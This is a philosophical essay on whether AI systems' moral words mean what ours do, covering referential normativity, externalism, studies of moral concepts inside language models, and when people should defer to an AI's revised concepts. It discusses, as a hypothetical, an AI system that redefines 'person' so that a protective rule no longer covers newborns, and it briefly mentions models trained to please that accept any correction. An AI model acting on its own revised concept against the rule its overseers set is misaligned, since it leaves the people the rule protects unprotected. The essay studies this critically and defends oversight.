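Camil Golub has argued that expressivists, who hold that moral words mainly express attitudes, can do better. We can ignore another community's concepts if they don't compete with ours. If they do compete, then which community is right is an ordinary moral question, and we can argue that our claims are true and theirs false. Eklund asks why our claims would be the true ones. An expressivist could appeal to how the world is, but so could a realist. The explanation that the role of "ought" determines what it applies to isn't special to expressivism either.

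### Whether a word's role can fix what it applies to

Eklund calls the idea in that last reply referential normativity. A concept is referentially normative if its normative role is enough to determine what it applies to. If "ought" is like this, any community that uses a word as we use "ought" is talking about the same thing we are, so the community with another "ought" is impossible. Wedgwood's account of "better", which came up as a reply to Horgan and Timmons, is the best-known theory of this kind.

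McPherson illustrates the idea with the word "and". If you accept two sentences, you may join them with "and", and if you accept the joined sentence, you may infer either part. These rules arguably determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. Similarly, the role of "ought" in deciding what to do perhaps determines what it applies to.

The comparison has an obvious weakness. The rules for "and" specify which sentences follow from which, so it is unsurprising that they affect when those sentences are true. But the role of "ought" is to guide action, and Eklund finds it mysterious how such a role could select one set of actions from all the others.

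A philosopher could make the role more specific. Hare held that moral judgments prescribe actions, apply equally to all similar cases, and override other considerations. He tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features alone. If he had succeeded, everybody who made moral judgments would have been committed to it. But the more specific the role is, the easier it is to imagine people whose words have a slightly different one. None of their words would do quite what "ought" does, so they would have a rival system of concepts for running their lives rather than a rival "ought", and we could wonder which system to use. Eklund calls this the embarrassment of riches.

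McPherson's more basic objection is that referential normativity wouldn't give ardent realists what they want even if it were true. A word could follow the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" from then on. Those rules would fix its meaning completely, but reality surely wouldn't favour using it. The role of "ought" might likewise fix its extension without reality favouring its use. This objection is convincing, because even if referential normativity rules out a rival word with the same role, the absence of a rival doesn't make a standard a normative joint.

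### The ardent realist's reply to the third premise

McPherson thinks ardent realists can answer the challenge directly. Some standards only set rules for an activity. Chess has variants, such as crazyhouse, and their existence need not trouble chess players. A move can also be one you ought to make by the rules of good chess but ought not to make by the rules of etiquette, because it would embarrass your opponent. Other concepts are supposed to have real authority over what we do. For these, McPherson thinks, it doesn't make sense to suppose that two authoritative standards require opposite things. Ardent realism is true if some actions have a property with this authority and no competing action has one.

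Someone who prefers the other community's concepts will say that their property has authority*. McPherson replies that the symmetry is supposed to be a fact about the world, not a limit on what we can know or prove, so even an all-knowing being would see nothing that favoured one property over the other. But a property with real authority just is one that is favoured in this way, so if the symmetry holds, neither property has any authority. Insisting on the symmetry therefore amounts to denying that there are authoritative properties. That denial may be correct, but it is nihilism, which realists already knew they had to answer.

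This reply shows that Dasgupta can't establish his third premise just by inventing words like "shmoral status". An ardent realist disputes that such a word names something with as much authority as moral status. Dasgupta has a separate argument against one kind of joint. Some realists believe in moral properties that are not part of the natural world, and he argues that such properties would have no authority over us. For natural properties, Eklund's example about taste raises a similar doubt.

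But McPherson only describes what would make ardent realism true, and gives no evidence that any property has the required authority. McPherson also allows that the nature of such authority might be beyond human understanding, but doesn't find that position attractive. The third premise is therefore neither proved nor refuted. Someone can consistently believe in normative joints, but there is no agreed way to find one.

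### The person example, with joints and without them

Eklund developed his puzzle for the most general words, such as "ought", and "person" is less general. McPherson thinks generality is the wrong test. "Courageous" is more specific than "good chess move", but people use "courageous" to make authoritative claims about how to live. "Person" has a similar use in a rule against harming persons, because it specifies whom the rule's followers must protect, so the puzzle arises for it too. Here, "person*" stands for the AI system's concept, which covers only self-aware planners.

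Suppose normative joints exist. A nurse who says that a newborn is a person is correct, and so is the system when it says that a newborn is not a person*. Reality might still favour using person* to decide whom to protect. People would then have applied their own concept correctly, but it would have been the wrong concept to use. None of the four verdicts describes this error, because a misapplication requires getting the concept's extension wrong. The system would have changed the subject, which looked like a fault when the question was whether it had followed its instructions, but the change would have brought it closer to the standard that reality favours.

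It is equally possible that reality favours "person" and that the system has moved to a concept that fits it less well. The system's evidence includes records of speech, which show how people use "person", and studies of behaviour, which may show which creatures plan, but neither shows which concept has authority. If people have any access to normative joints, it is presumably through the moral judgments they are surest of, such as the judgment that newborns need protection. A system that claimed to have found a joint that excludes newborns would have to explain how it found it and why people's firm judgment doesn't reflect it.

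If there are no normative joints, whether the revision is an error or a correction depends on the standard someone brings to it. Leaving out newborns is an error by the standard of the people who wrote the rule, but not by a standard that ties protection to being a person*. Neither side has overlooked a fact about which standard to use. This is uncomfortable for the nurse, who wants to say that the system has missed something any mind ought to see.

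If reality favours no particular set of moral concepts, the system also can't claim to have discovered that people were using the wrong concept all along. It can still make ordinary mistakes. If it said that newborns feel no pain, or that its definition matches how people use the word, it would be wrong whatever moral standard anyone preferred. The company's rule also supplies a standard for the job, much as the offside rule does for a referee. A referee who thinks a different offside rule would be fairer can argue for it, but disallowing a goal under that new rule before it is adopted is still a bad call.

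Whether reality favours one concept also matters more in some cases than in others. Eklund notes that the puzzle would matter less if rival concepts rarely led to different verdicts, because an action that was right under all of them would need no further defence. "Person" and "person*" both apply to nearly all adults, so we can know that the rule protects a healthy forty-year-old without choosing between them. They differ over newborns, people with late dementia and perhaps apes. A rule could protect everyone who falls under either concept, and for a rule against inflicting injury that may require little sacrifice. But a hospital with only one free bed could not so easily avoid choosing between the concepts.

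## From 2021: what fixes the meaning of an AI system's moral words

When the AI system says that a newborn is not a person, it may be making a false statement about persons or a true one about person*. That depends on what the system's word "person" refers to, which in turn depends on what gives an AI system's words their meaning. Cappelen and Dever addressed this question in their 2021 book, after finding that writers on AI had made almost no use of the externalism of Kripke, Putnam and Burge.

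### The loan program

Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, which rates a woman called Lucie as high risk, so the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes the program's output mean that she is high risk. The bank shows her the calculations inside the program's neural network, which has roughly 150,000 connections, but they don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever think that what a program represents depends on its history and surroundings. They compare it to a dollar bill, whose value depends on how people treat it and can't be explained by studying its threads.

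Kripke's theory as it stands doesn't fit the program, because SmartCredit never pointed at a risky borrower and introduced a name, and it doesn't intend to use a word as other speakers do. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a pattern that covers both people and machines, and they suggest that training can replace the naming ceremony. Programmers label thousands of past borrowers as high or low risk, score the program on how closely it matches the labels, and adjust its connections to improve the score. After enough rounds, its output stands for high risk because that is the property they trained it on.

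Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The program might then represent "high risk", or it might represent "high risk, or one of A, B and C". Which one it represents depends on whether its meaning comes from what the labelled borrowers have in common or from what the programmer meant to mark.

The scoring method used in training can also affect what the program represents. Suppose the program gives a borrower who is in fact high risk a 1% chance of being so, and then lowers that to 0.1%. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, a common measure, but by 50% under log loss, another common measure, so training with log loss discourages confident mistakes more strongly. If bitcoin speculators are unusually hard to assess, one scoring method might produce a program that represents high-risk borrowers, and the other a program that represents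 bitcoin speculators together with everyone else who is high risk. Between two such readings, Cappelen and Dever favour the one that gives the program's users more knowledge.

The same choices arise for "harm". Suppose the people who trained the shopping app's system labelled cases like the phone buyer's as harmless. If their intention to mark harm fixes the word's meaning, the system can disagree with their labels and be right. If the labelled cases alone fix it, the system is wrong to call the phone buyer harmed, however good its argument. Asking which reading gives users more knowledge doesn't help much, because people who disagree about whether the phone buyer was harmed will also disagree about which reading does that.

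### Concepts that people don't have

In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever consider a system whose concepts match none of ours, which they call alien content. People in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other records, and finds a factor shared by certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. People might have no word for this factor, and it might not fit any of their categories, such as disease or violence.

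One way to cope with an alien concept is what Cappelen and Dever call bridging, which means finding one of our own concepts to stand in for it. "Ouch", for example, expresses pain without stating anything, but a listener who takes it as "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters. People could also try integration, which means adopting the system's concept, for example by using "gloobish" to mean whatever property the system had found. This may be difficult, because deferring to someone perhaps requires believing that they know more than you, and it is unclear whether such a system knows anything in our sense.

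Bridging is risky when a rule is supposed to protect people. A manager who assumed the system's "person" meant roughly what ours does would have no reason to check whether the rule still covered newborns.

The source of a system's meanings may also be alien. Cappelen and Dever give the example of GPT-3, an early language model. Its sentence "snow is white" might get its meaning from English speakers' conventions, or from how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of GPT-3's training text, collects and stores pages.

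They don't think just anything can give words a meaning. We shouldn't believe a man who says that the position of the quartz crystals in his pet rock makes it report snow, because the crystals do nothing to explain why the supposed report would be true in some weather and false in other weather. Anyone who proposes an unfamiliar source of meaning has to show that it could do what meanings do, such as help us judge whether a system is responding well to its situation.

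This means Asimov's First Law could still work in a machine that lacks our concept of harm. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one of the machine's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing and plays a part in its thinking similar to the one harm plays in ours. That would help with injuries such as broken bones, but the original dispute would return in the phone buyer's case, because people disagree about whether he is flourishing.

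### Words inherited from people, or regulated by rewards

A language model learns from human writing by predicting how texts continue, so perhaps its "harm" means what ours does simply because it got the word from us. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) defends a view of this kind. Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one, so referring to something takes very little knowledge or experience of it. Reference depends on a chain of use that runs through a community of speakers and connects the word to the thing. The paper allows that someone might still doubt whether a model belongs to such a community.

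According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the chain needs no human supervision. Even a crude program that copies long runs of words from its source texts passes on their meaning. A program that picks each word separately, by how common it is, is a harder case because nothing connects its sentences as wholes to anything a person wrote.

Putnam and Kripke required more than a causal link, though. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam also expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as others do. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models can't plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires, though they accept that people can still learn true things from the outputs. If they are right, none of the four verdicts applies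 to the system's sentences, because those sentences have no literal meaning, but the nurse and the manager would still have to decide what to do with them.

The alternative to inheritance is that training rewards now regulate the model's words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) contrasts two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce probable text, whether or not it is true. In the second, people rate its answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. This second stage tends to remove inappropriate answers because of what they mean. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this kind of training gives a model's words a standard outside language.

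That standard could tie "harm" more firmly to harm, or to something else. Cappelen and Dever describe a program that predicts which loans customers will fail to repay. Its programmer then starts penalising each mistake by the amount it costs the bank. After that, the program is wrong more often about who will default. But perhaps it now predicts costly defaults instead, in which case it is not making more mistakes. A shopping company that penalised its system for every angry customer might similarly turn a detector of harm into a detector of costly complaints.

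The two accounts give different results when the model applies a word to things that people don't:

| What happens | If the model inherits our word | If rewards regulate its word |
|---|---|---|
| It says the phone buyer has been harmed. | This is a claim about harm. It is a correction if true and a misapplication if false, unless past use left such cases open. | This is a claim about whatever property the rewards have followed. If that property isn't harm, the model has changed the subject. |
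| It says a newborn is not a person. | This is almost certainly a misapplication. | This may be true of self-aware planners, but it is no guide to whom the rule protects. |
| People object. | Their objection is evidence that the model has made a mistake. | Their objection changes what the model means only if it changes later training. |

Both accounts could be partly true. A model may start out using a moral word with our meaning and drift away from that meaning as training continues. In the imagined AI version of Moral Twin Earth, this has already happened. Drift may be hard to detect by correcting the model and seeing whether it accepts the correction, as Burge's patient accepted his doctor's. A model that developers have trained to please users may accept the correction whatever the word means in its use.

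*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes distributional semantics, the view that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words rather than in such outside links. On this view, a model's "harm" means what ours does to the extent that it has the same relations to "injury", "blame" and "consent". The two meanings can therefore match partially, and researchers can look for the match inside the model.

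### From mazes to the inside of language models

An earlier line of research asked how a machine could find out which concepts a person is using. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that people can reach only through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

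They also worked out how costly such a mistake could be. The difference in performance between a machine that takes Alice's picture of the city into account and one that doesn't is at most

> γ × R × D / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward at stake and D measures how far her picture differs from the real city. The number γ, between 0 and 1, says how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 90 times R × D, and if γ is 0.99, it is 9,900 times R × D. A small difference in concepts can therefore lead to a large mistake about values when the machine plans far ahead.

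Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people simulated routes through simple mazes and asked them to judge which goal the walker preferred and whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts. Their answers were closer to those of a program that considered both questions together than to those of one that considered only preferences. However, the experimenters knew the true map of each maze, and the walker had merely missed part of it, whereas nobody has a comparable reference for what counts as harm.

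Researchers have since looked for moral concepts in language models themselves. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half had learned only to predict text, and the rest were versions of the same models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The study used five moral concerns that some psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care, which concerns suffering, is the closest to harm.

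The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each concern and recorded its internal activity. They compared the average activity for care scenarios with the average for other scenarios to find a direction inside the model that stood for care, and did the same for the other concerns. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, without showing the models the labels.

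In all seven text-prediction models, each direction distinguished posts about its concern from a comparison group. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation, so some directions worked only weakly. Later training affected the gaps differently in different models. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in a small Llama model, while all five gaps shrank in a small Qwen model. When Yu and colleagues pushed the models' activity along each direction, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire moved roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

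These findings fit a mixture of the two accounts. The models first learned a recognisable moral structure from human writing, and training with rewards then altered it. But the study concerns broad themes that people had already labelled, so it might not distinguish a model whose "harm" meant setbacks to people's interests from one whose "harm" meant loss of independence. Both would probably react to a post about someone being beaten up.

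### How models treat animals and themselves

Animals and AI systems are closer to the disputed boundary. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, collected 1,003 statements expressing attitudes that put animals' interests below people's, such as a remark about loving a new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. The models condemned using animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%, which roughly follows Western custom. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical.

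The researchers also gave seven models questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists had already used with people. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people did when asked about it directly. But in dilemmas about sinking boats, they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. The models showed no preference for the human when the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, and they tended to favour the animal when it was the more capable. Most adults, by contrast, would save a human over a chimpanzee even if the human were less intelligent.

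Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may weigh mental capacity rather than species itself. The revision in the person example relies on the same idea, and a newborn has less mental capacity than an adult chimpanzee, so the example isn't far-fetched. But choosing whom to save is different from deciding who is a person, since someone who thinks both are persons may still have to choose between them. The questionnaires were also probably in the models' training data, and the models may have learned which answers sound ethical.

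In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found a seemingly unintended shift. Developers train models not to claim that they are conscious, because such claims can mislead users. The researchers asked three small models to rate how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10. They compared the ratings with those from 500 people and from versions of the models in which the researchers had reversed the effect of safety training.

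| What the question was about | Ordinary models | Safety training reversed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | – |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| The model's own personhood | 1.27 | 4.01 | – |

The difference for humans was not statistically significant. The ordinary models agreed closely with people about chatbots and other technology but attributed much less mind to animals than people did. Reversing the safety training brought the models' view of animals closer to people's but also made them attribute far more mind to technology than people did.

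This is the best evidence so far that training can change how a model applies such concepts without giving it any new reason to. If a system's view of apes changed after safety training, its developers should suspect a side effect before concluding that it had discovered something. The study is limited evidence about "person", because having a mind is different from being a person, and larger models may behave differently. Safety training also affects more than claims about consciousness, so to narrow down the cause, Kim and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to make the models agree that they were conscious. Their ratings of animals' minds rose again, to 7.54.

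### How well models analyse concepts

Besides applying the word differently, the system in the person example proposed a definition and dismissed an apparent counterexample, which takes philosophical skill. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested this skill on 20 concepts, including friend, game, lie and consent. Starting from a simple definition of each concept, one copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. In one version, three models from different companies took random turns for 50 rounds. In another, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, worked alone for ten rounds.

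The first rounds often went well. One definition called a game an activity done for fun, and Opus offered as a counterexample a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Everyone who checked it accepted it. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus counted that as a game and cited developmental psychologists in support, but four of the five human judges said it wasn't one.

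Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose for about two rounds and then stayed level, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The later definitions tended to become lists of special cases. The five human judges, who were the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, checked 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had produced alone. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. The judges often disagreed with each other too, and pairs of them agreed on between 57% and 78% of the items.

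When Opus and a human judge disagreed, Opus had nearly always accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. A system with this weakness would be more likely to add a clause about newborns than to leave them out. That would be safer, but the definition could still be a poor account of what a person is. Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play 50 rounds, so human definitions might also have become long and clumsy.

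A system also has to recognise good objections. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, the mind, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Human experts rated each critique, and the researchers measured how often models ranked critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. On this measure, where lower is better, random answers scored 0.173, GPT-5 scored 0.080 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

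One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this objection at or near zero, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1. A better critique targets the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

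Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It improved Opus 4.1's score slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and made Claude Sonnet 4's worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers mainly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Their measure has weaknesses. One person supplied most of the ratings, and model-written critiques were more often weak, so a model could score well partly by recognising their style.

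Skill of this kind matters most if Sayre-McCord is right that moral words refer to whatever groupings the best moral theory recognises. But skill doesn't establish that an AI's words refer to the same things as ours, because an AI that meant person* by "person" could also be very good at working out what falls under person*.

### Cases that nobody has judged

Experiments can show how far a model's use of a word overlaps with ours on cases we have already judged. But agreement on familiar cases, such as injuries and thefts, doesn't establish that the model's "harm" and ours refer to the same thing, as the example of hearts and kidneys showed.

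Researchers could get somewhat further by recording the model's verdict on a new kind of case before anyone else had considered the case, then having people discuss it without seeing that verdict. If the model's verdicts repeatedly matched the ones people later reached, it would be reasonable to think the model was following the same concept, although it might instead have learned our prejudices well enough to predict them. If the model and people disagreed, the result alone wouldn't show whether one side was mistaken or the two were using different concepts.

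If externalism is true, looking inside the model can't settle what its moral words mean either. The same internal direction could stand for harm in one model and likely complaints in another, depending on which of these each model's raters were attending to. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the training history, including what the raters saw, what instructions they had, and which answers they marked down and why.

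### Whether theories about human morality carry over

Most theories of what moral words mean were made with human speakers in mind. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks whether they would still work for an AI system with its own ethics. Lu thinks a system would have its own ethics if it could work out its own moral principles, aim to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu thinks no current language model meets these conditions, so what people call a model's ethics belongs, in Lu's view, to its designers.

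Lu compares this with board games. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited massive calculation and human-written rules. When AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, professionals began to study its moves, and it became natural to say that AlphaGo understood the game. If a system's moral judgments were equally original and people learned from them, Lu thinks it would be reasonable to call the morality its own. Lu doesn't claim that such a system would be conscious or morally responsible.

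The conditions are useful, but Lu's case against current models is less convincing. Lu says they can't reason morally because they produce judgments by predicting the next word and can't derive their own principles. But Lu also wants to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so predicting words shouldn't count against them. We can test whether they can derive principles, and Drucker and Mahowald's models did propose and revise definitions, though not very well.

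Lu expects many existing theories to need substantial revision before they apply to such a system, and some would need more than others. Boyd's theory ties goodness to human needs, and could apply to a machine's claims about those needs much as it applies to a doctor's. Expressivists would have more work, because they would first have to explain what it is for a machine to take a stance.

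## The 2020s: when to defer to an AI's revised concept

In one version of Conitzer's story about humans who serve ants, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept. The humans may do almost anything to keep the ants safe, except alter an ant hill or move the ants into space. They fill other planets with laboratories, begin to intervene on volcanoes and meteorites, and work on moving the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The ants stay on Earth and don't know that planets exist. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different ant hills, but the rule forbids it.

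In another version, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. A spaceship engineer may submit theories of what the ants would want, but hasn't had time to study the existing theories.

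Freezing a concept protects the ants from a bad reinterpretation but also deprives them of the benefits of a better concept. The Council could provide those benefits, but no ant can tell a correct reading of ant wishes from the Council's own opinions. Conitzer doubts that there is always a correct reading, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. Simply maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain would mostly reflect the Council's own view of what is good for them.

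People are better placed than the ants, at least for now. The shopping app's AI system can explain to a manager why it thinks the phone buyer has been harmed, and the manager can argue back. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will never get too far ahead for people to weigh in usefully, but sees no reason to be confident of it. Between these extremes, people can follow some of a system's reasons but have to take others on trust.

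### What would justify deferring

If "harm" refers the way "water" does, or names a cluster of properties as Boyd thought, people should accept the system's revision when the system uses the word for the same thing they do and classifies cases more accurately. The system's training history is evidence about whether the word refers to the same thing, and comparing users who had the desire-shaping feature with those who didn't is evidence about whether the system classifies cases more accurately.

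For conceptual engineers, an AI's ability to predict the effects of a new concept better than anyone would be a good reason to consider its proposal, but not enough to justify adopting it. The people who use the concept still have to accept the change, and the AI's knowledge of consequences doesn't show that they should let it choose for them.

If reality favours no particular moral concepts, somebody has to choose a standard before anyone can say that an AI system does better by that standard. Suppose a hospital decides that its rule protects every being that can suffer. The system may then be the most reliable way to identify which beings can suffer. The hospital can't defer to it in the same way about the choice of standard, because on this view there is no fact about which standard is right.

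Conitzer thinks moral realists may feel more comfortable leaving their future to a superintelligent system, since it would be more likely than people to find out what is right. But people might not like what it found. Conitzer imagines that the right thing turns out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

Even a system that knew what was right might not do it. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a superintelligence would have to be moral if there are moral truths, if it can know them, and if sincerely judging that you ought to do something always motivates you to do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards a link between judgment and motivation. Dung grants the link for the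 sake of argument but denies that it makes anyone safer. Some people can write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation to act on them. Philosophers who believe in the link usually say that such people don't sincerely make the judgments they write down. They could say the same of an AI that wrote that killing is wrong and then killed everyone.

A company could therefore use the system's verdict about the phone buyer and still leave a person in charge of the app.

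### A threshold for deferring

Suppose there is something for the system to be right about. People can then compare the mistake of accepting a bad revision with the mistake of rejecting a good one. Let *p* be the chance that the revision is a correction, *L* the loss from wrongly deferring, and *M* the loss from wrongly refusing. The expected loss from deferring is (1 − *p*) × *L*, and the expected loss from refusing is *p* × *M*. Deferring is better when the first is smaller, which works out as:

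> Defer if *p* > *L* / (*L* + *M*).

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system's word refers to the same thing as people's word, and a 90% chance that, if it does, the system is right about the new cases. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Situation | *L* | *M* | Threshold | Expected loss if people defer | Expected loss if they refuse | Better choice |
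|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken revision is hard to undo | 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 14 | 7.2 | Refuse |
| People can undo it quickly | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 7.2 | Defer |
| People can undo it quickly, and can also accept it later at little cost | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 1.4 | Refuse for now |

In the first situation, people should refuse to defer even though the system is probably right. In the second, the answer changes because deferring is reversible. The third shows that refusing can be reversible too. If waiting a year for better evidence would do little harm, people can reasonably wait even when deferring would be fairly safe.

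In an interview for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein argued for handing the most important decisions to AI systems and discussed whether people should be able to take back control. Given the numbers above, being able to take back control could determine whether people should hand over a decision at all.

The harm revision and the person revision have very different thresholds. If the system is wrong about harm and people defer to it, the company loses some sales, but if it is right and people ignore it, the app may go on damaging many lives. With *L* at 5 and *M* at 20, the threshold is only 0.2. The proposal to stop protecting newborns might have an *L* of 1,000 and an *M* of 10, which puts the threshold at 0.99.

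### Where the formula fails

Someone has to estimate *L* and *M*, and the two sides in a dispute over a moral concept will give different numbers. A nurse thinks that leaving newborns unprotected would be a catastrophe, but under a standard that protects only beings capable of self-aware planning, it would be almost no loss. If the system that proposes the revision also estimates the losses, it is judging its own proposal.

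The formula also counts every revision that isn't a correction as a loss. But a revision that settles an open boundary may do no damage, and a change of subject may be a good proposal. In those cases people need to compare the concepts directly. And if there are no normative joints, *p* can cover only narrower questions, such as whether the system has applied people's existing concept correctly.

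Averages can also hide a disaster. A doctor with a bad definition of "person" endangers their own patients, but a system that thousands of hospitals use would make the same mistake in all of them at once. The hospitals could restore the old definition the next day, but they couldn't undo the injuries. When harm can't be undone, people may sensibly want a fixed limit that no calculation can override.

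A favourable result also does not give the system authority to act. A patient may refuse a treatment that would probably help, and a community may be entitled to decide whom its rules protect even when a machine would probably decide better.

### Replacing one's own judgment, or weighing the system's

People who have a good estimate of a system's reliability still have to decide what to do with their own opinions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two approaches to a system that knows more than its user in some field. Under what Lange calls AI preemptionism, the user sets aside their own reasons and adopts the system's answer. Under the total evidence view, the user treats the answer as a strong reason and weighs it alongside their own.

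The case for setting your own reasons aside is that a better judge's record is enough reason to defer, and mixing in your own judgment can only make the result worse. Suppose the system is right about one kind of yes-or-no question 95% of the time, a nurse is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of those, or about 82.6%. When they disagree, a nurse who sets aside her own judgment will be 95% confident in the system's answer. If she counts her disagreement as evidence, she will still side with the system, but with 82.6% confidence. In the first situation in the table, the threshold is 83.3%, so she would defer if she set her judgment aside and refuse if she counted it.

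Lange rejects preemptionism because the usual objections to it are stronger when the authority is a machine. A user who knows that a system is usually right may assume that it has already considered the user's own reasons, when it hasn't. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which gives others a chance to notice a problem, but many AI systems give no such signs. When a system gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who drops their own reasoning is left with none.

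On Lange's own account, users should defer to a proven system by default, but hold back in any of these circumstances:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these applies, the user defers, so in easy cases the account is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The main difference is that the user must stay alert. Lange hopes that staying alert will also keep doctors and other experts from losing their skills. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify for default deference. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one well-defined job and have gone through clinical trials.

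People have several reasons not to defer to the revised concept of a person. Nobody has tested the shopping app's system on questions about who is a person, and its definition leaves out the fact that newborns feel pain. The revised concept of harm is harder to dismiss, since the system has a lot of information about what the app does to its users. People have good reason to defer to it on whether the phone buyer's savings are shrinking, but less reason to defer on whether that makes him a victim.

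Many philosophers are uneasy about deferring on moral questions even to a good judge. Suppose the manager cancels the scheme and can give no reason except that the system called it harm. The decision may be correct, but the manager couldn't explain it to the phone buyer or recognise the next scheme of the same kind. This is a good reason to want the system's arguments as well as its verdicts, but it doesn't justify ignoring a reliable warning, because the people the app hurts need protection more than the manager needs moral understanding.

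### When the system blames evolution

The system could reply that people's resistance is the mistake. Adults who protected newborns left more descendants, so natural selection would have made people feel strongly about newborns whether or not newborns are persons. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the reasoning with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that someone had given you the pill, you should conclude that you have no good reason to hold the belief, but not that it is false. Similarly, a debunking argument about newborns could at most show that people's confidence that newborns are persons is unsupported. It couldn't show that they are not persons, and it gives no support to self-aware planning as the alternative.

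The argument also counts against beliefs worth keeping. Natural selection probably explains why people think pain is bad and why they care about their own plans, so a system that dropped every belief with such an origin would have no reason left to protect anyone. Dale and Saad worry that a system trained to reject prejudice against animals on these grounds might go on to reject well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family. The system's own concept is open to the same objection, because it came from training data and rewards that may not have tracked moral truth either.

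Dale and Saad don't want AI systems to ignore all debunking arguments, since some human values may deserve to be abandoned. But they think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one won't by itself make a dangerous system safe. They compare civilisation to a child, who can recover from most mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys the child's future. In the formula's terms, *L* is usually larger than *M*. The comparison assumes that people will eventually overcome their present errors. In a society that kept slaves, a cautious system would have made the victims wait for that to happen, which is why Dale and Saad also want overseers to be able to correct the system.

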